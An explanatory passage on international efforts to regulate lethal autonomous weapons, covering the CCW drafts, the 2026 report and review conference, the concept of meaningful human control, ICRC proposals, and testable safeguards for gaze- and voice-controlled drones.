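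The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, shows what such an agreement might require. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person sets the target's parameters.

An operator could therefore use the same voice interface to give some orders that the draft covers and others that it doesn't. If the operator says "attack that truck" and the drone attacks only that truck, a person has selected the target. If the operator says "attack any rocket launcher in that valley", the drone selects the targets, so the draft applies.

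The draft mentions interfaces only briefly. States "should provide" understandable human-machine interfaces, along with instructions and training. They should also make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself, and should take steps against automation bias. They should limit the weapon's types of targets, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements it can carry out alone.

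#### What disappeared in September

The experts revised the draft again before their last session. They adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair said at a meeting recorded by the United Nations. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

That agreement came at a price. Drawing on a Washington Post investigation, IANS describes how American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the document. Several of the deletions would have affected interface designers directly:

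| Deleted language | What it could have meant for an interface |
|---|---|
| People must review military targets that AI identifies before an attack | A confirmation step with enough evidence to judge the target |
| Weapons must operate predictably and reliably | Published limits on misread commands |
| Traceability and explainability | Logs that connect an attack with the order and the data behind it |
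| References to design and development | A duty to consider these points before the weapon is in use |

The report still treats human judgement and control as necessary for complying with the law. IANS does not list the clause on understandable interfaces among the deletions, but that is only weak evidence that it was kept. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judges the text incomplete but good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

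#### The review conference

At their review conference in November, member states did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the final night, at around 2:00 on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold criticises the outcome, but the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

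The two verdicts differ partly on whether a non-binding text would change anything. Such a text could influence the specifications armed forces write when they buy drones, but it would not help much against a state that does not want the safeguards.

The UN General Assembly has also taken up the issue, and its resolution 79/62 of December 2024 led to informal consultations among all UN members. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, is a briefing for those consultations on the experts' work. Assembly resolutions don't bind states to rules on weapons. But the Assembly decides by vote, so supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use it to open negotiations that no single country can veto, as supporters of a nuclear weapons ban did in 2016. Løvold thinks the treaty's supporters will now have to look outside the CCW. The countries with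 the most advanced drones would probably stay away from such negotiations.

### What makes control meaningful?

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that human control would require predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the chance to act and intervene in time, and accountability. A good interface can give the user much of that information and some of the time needed to intervene, but it can't make an unpredictable weapon predictable.

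The CCW drafts use a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that states were still debating its meaning in September 2025. Critics of a treaty can cite that debate as evidence that the concept is too vague for law, although the directive's "appropriate levels" is no clearer.

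#### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed a more exact account in 2018, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a fact emerges that would make the attack wrong, the system's behaviour should change. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood what the system could do and recognised their moral responsibility for it.

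Suppose an operator sees two parked trucks in a drone's video, looks at one and says "engage that one". The operator has good reasons to attack that truck, because it has just fired a rocket and nobody is near it.

| What happens next | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The eye tracker picks the other truck, and the drone attacks it | Fails, because the attack doesn't follow the operator's reasons | Can hold, if a commander knew the tracker made such errors and accepted the risk |
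| People walk up to the right truck, and the drone attacks anyway | Fails | Can hold, if the operator knew the drone would not react to them |
| The drone would hold fire if people came close, but the operator approves by habit and nobody in the chain understands how it decides | Can hold | Fails |

In the case of the wrong truck, highlighting the selected vehicle before the attack could restore tracking, if the operator has time to look. In the case of the people, the operator needs live video and a working abort command. A display alone would not fix the last case, because what's missing is someone's understanding.

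Investigators can't establish tracking from a recording of one successful attack, because tracking also depends on what the drone would have done if people had approached. Testers have to stage that situation to find out. To establish tracing, investigators need records of the order, the training and the known faults, and even these may not show what someone understood.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. That makes the account useful for weapons that have to react in seconds, but a government could also abuse it by naming a distant official as the responsible person. Tracing partly guards against this because it requires that person to understand the system, which would rule out a minister who has never learned how the eye tracker fails.

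### What the different positions would mean for a drone

Few states openly argue for weapons without human control. They disagree mainly about whether the details belong in a treaty.

| Position | What it would require of a drone interface |
|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Common minimum standards for every member's interfaces, if negotiators keep the earlier draft's provisions |
| Red Cross proposals | No option to set people as a target for autonomous attack, and a list of permitted targets limited to objects such as tanks and radars |
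| US preference for voluntary norms | The features in its own directive, which other countries could adopt or ignore |
| Russian reliance on existing law | No specific feature, as long as commanders can comply with the laws of war |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement in November. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Supporters argue that governments wrote the present laws of war with human decisions in mind. An army that gives its operators time to check targets may also fear an enemy that doesn't, and a treaty would deal with that problem.

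Russia replied that existing law already governs these weapons, and an attack on an ambulance is indeed illegal whether a pilot, an operator or a drone chose the target. But the law's general duties don't specify how long an abort may take, or whether a misheard word may release a missile. The American Directive 3000.09 deals with this better, and is more specific about interfaces than the December draft that treaty supporters were willing to build on. However, it covers only US forces, and the president has already ordered a rewrite.

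#### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports a treaty and wants firmer limits than the drafts contain. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning all autonomous weapons that are triggered by people's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

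Under this proposal, an operator could apparently still select one enemy fighter by gaze and voice, because the ban concerns autonomous weapons. But the operator could not tell the drone to "attack anyone carrying a rifle on that ridge". An interface could enforce this by rejecting any order that specifies a type of person instead of a target the operator has identified.

The ICRC would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, whose status doesn't change with their use. A civilian bus, by contrast, can become a lawful target while it carries troops and lose that status when they get off, and a drone acting on an old order might not detect the change. The December draft restricted targets more loosely, to "military objects", and in August the ICRC objected that this restriction had since been removed.

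This restriction would make autonomous weapons less useful militarily, because they could not attack enemy troops moving in ordinary trucks. A drone could still attack those trucks if its operator picked each one.

### Safeguards that engineers can test

Most of these rules use general terms, such as "understandable" or "timely", but the experiments on drone control suggest more specific safeguards. In the table, "required" means required by American policy, "proposed" means proposed in the CCW drafts or by the Red Cross, and "inferred" means inferred from the engineering evidence alone.

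| Safeguard | Status | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate commands for weapons | Inferred | Give every other command in loud noise and count weapon activations |
| Positive confirmation of each target | Proposed in general form as human review, then deleted; the exact step is inferred | Insert wrong targets and count how many the operator approves |
| Visible system state | Required | Pause the exercise and ask what the next command will do |
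| Working abort | Deactivation procedures required; timely deactivation proposed; a time limit inferred | Measure the time from the operator's decision until the attack stops |
| Logs | Auditable technology required; recording each order inferred | Have an outsider reconstruct an attack from the record |
| Tests in realistic conditions | Required and proposed | Repeat the tests with vibration, gloves, stress and jamming |
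| Limit on drones per operator | Inferred | Add drones until the operator starts to miss inserted errors |

#### Weapon commands and confirmation

A misheard navigation order should never be able to fire a weapon. Designers can prevent this by putting a physical switch in the firing circuit, so that speech alone can't fire the weapon. Engineers can verify this by checking the wiring. Using unusual words for weapon orders would be harder to verify, because it would take a huge number of trials to show that a recogniser almost never confuses them.

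Positive confirmation means that the system acts only if the operator approves. This rules out designs in which the system acts unless the operator objects, like the 30-second veto in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require positive confirmation for autonomous weapons. The US Air Force says it reserves the release decision on its new drones for a human operator, but that statement covers only one programme.

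#### How fast is a working abort?

To be "timely", deactivation has to happen before the weapon hits. In a hypothetical case, an attack drone is 20 seconds from its target. The operator needs 6 seconds to notice a child near the target and 1 second to say "stop". The system then takes 1.5 seconds to recognize the command, and the data link adds half a second, so the order reaches the drone after 9 seconds.

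If the software misses the word, the operator may take 3 seconds to notice, and the repeated order arrives after 15 seconds. A third attempt would come too late. Abioye's recogniser identified "stop" 64% of the time in 80 decibels of noise. At that rate, both attempts would fail about 13% of the time (0.36²), and probably more often in practice, because the same noise affects both. A button would be a better abort control, with voice as a backup.

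A missile that accepts no commands after launch cannot be aborted in flight. The display should make that clear before the operator fires.

#### Logs and the number of drones

A log for gaze and voice control should contain more than the final command. If the software rated two trucks at 0.55 and 0.45 and selected the first, an investigator needs both figures, the video the operator saw and any later change to the order. The December draft would require states to have ways of investigating possible violations, which would be hard without such records. Neither the directive nor the draft specifically requires recordings of an operator's eyes or voice, and privacy is a good reason to keep them only for weapon orders.

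Neither text sets a maximum number of drones per operator. The draft limits the engagements a weapon can carry out on its own, so one person could still supervise fifty weapons that each stay within that limit. Any maximum should be based on how well operators catch errors rather than on how much the fleet achieves. The best fleet size can differ between these two measures, as it did in the inspection experiment by Xu and colleagues. The right maximum will also differ between tasks, which is a reason for a rule to require a test of how well operators catch errors instead of setting a fixed number.

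### When the drone has no link

Controls on the ground have no effect once the drone loses contact, for example because an enemy jams the radio. Armed forces want drones that keep working when that happens. On this view, a treaty that concentrates on confirmation buttons and abort commands would regulate the easiest case, in which the operator can still reach the drone.

The usual reply is that people can control the drone before launch by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long. The December draft takes this approach and would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

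Tighter limits on a drone's search area and time make the commander's knowledge much more likely to remain accurate. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at a rate of two per square kilometre per hour. A drone permitted to search 25 square kilometres for an hour would meet about 50 vehicles that weren't there when the commander gave the order. If the drone were limited to one square kilometre and ten minutes, the expected number would be about 0.3.

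Advance limits on the target, especially the Red Cross's restriction to objects that are military by nature, also reduce the problem but don't remove it. A tank can drive into a crowded street, or its crew can surrender, and a drone that only recognises tanks would miss either change.

The planning screen is the important part of the interface for this kind of mission, because gaze and voice are poor tools for setting exact boundaries. "That valley" has no clear edge, and a language model may fill in a missing distance without alerting the operator. It would be sensible for the interface to reject any weapon order that lacks a target type, a boundary, an expiry time or a maximum number of attacks, and to show all four on a map before launch, though no text requires this.

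The drone must also be able to keep to the limits. Jamming that cuts its radio may also disrupt satellite navigation, and without knowing its position, the drone can't reliably stay inside a boundary. It can still read its own clock, so a short expiry time is the limit it is most likely to keep to.
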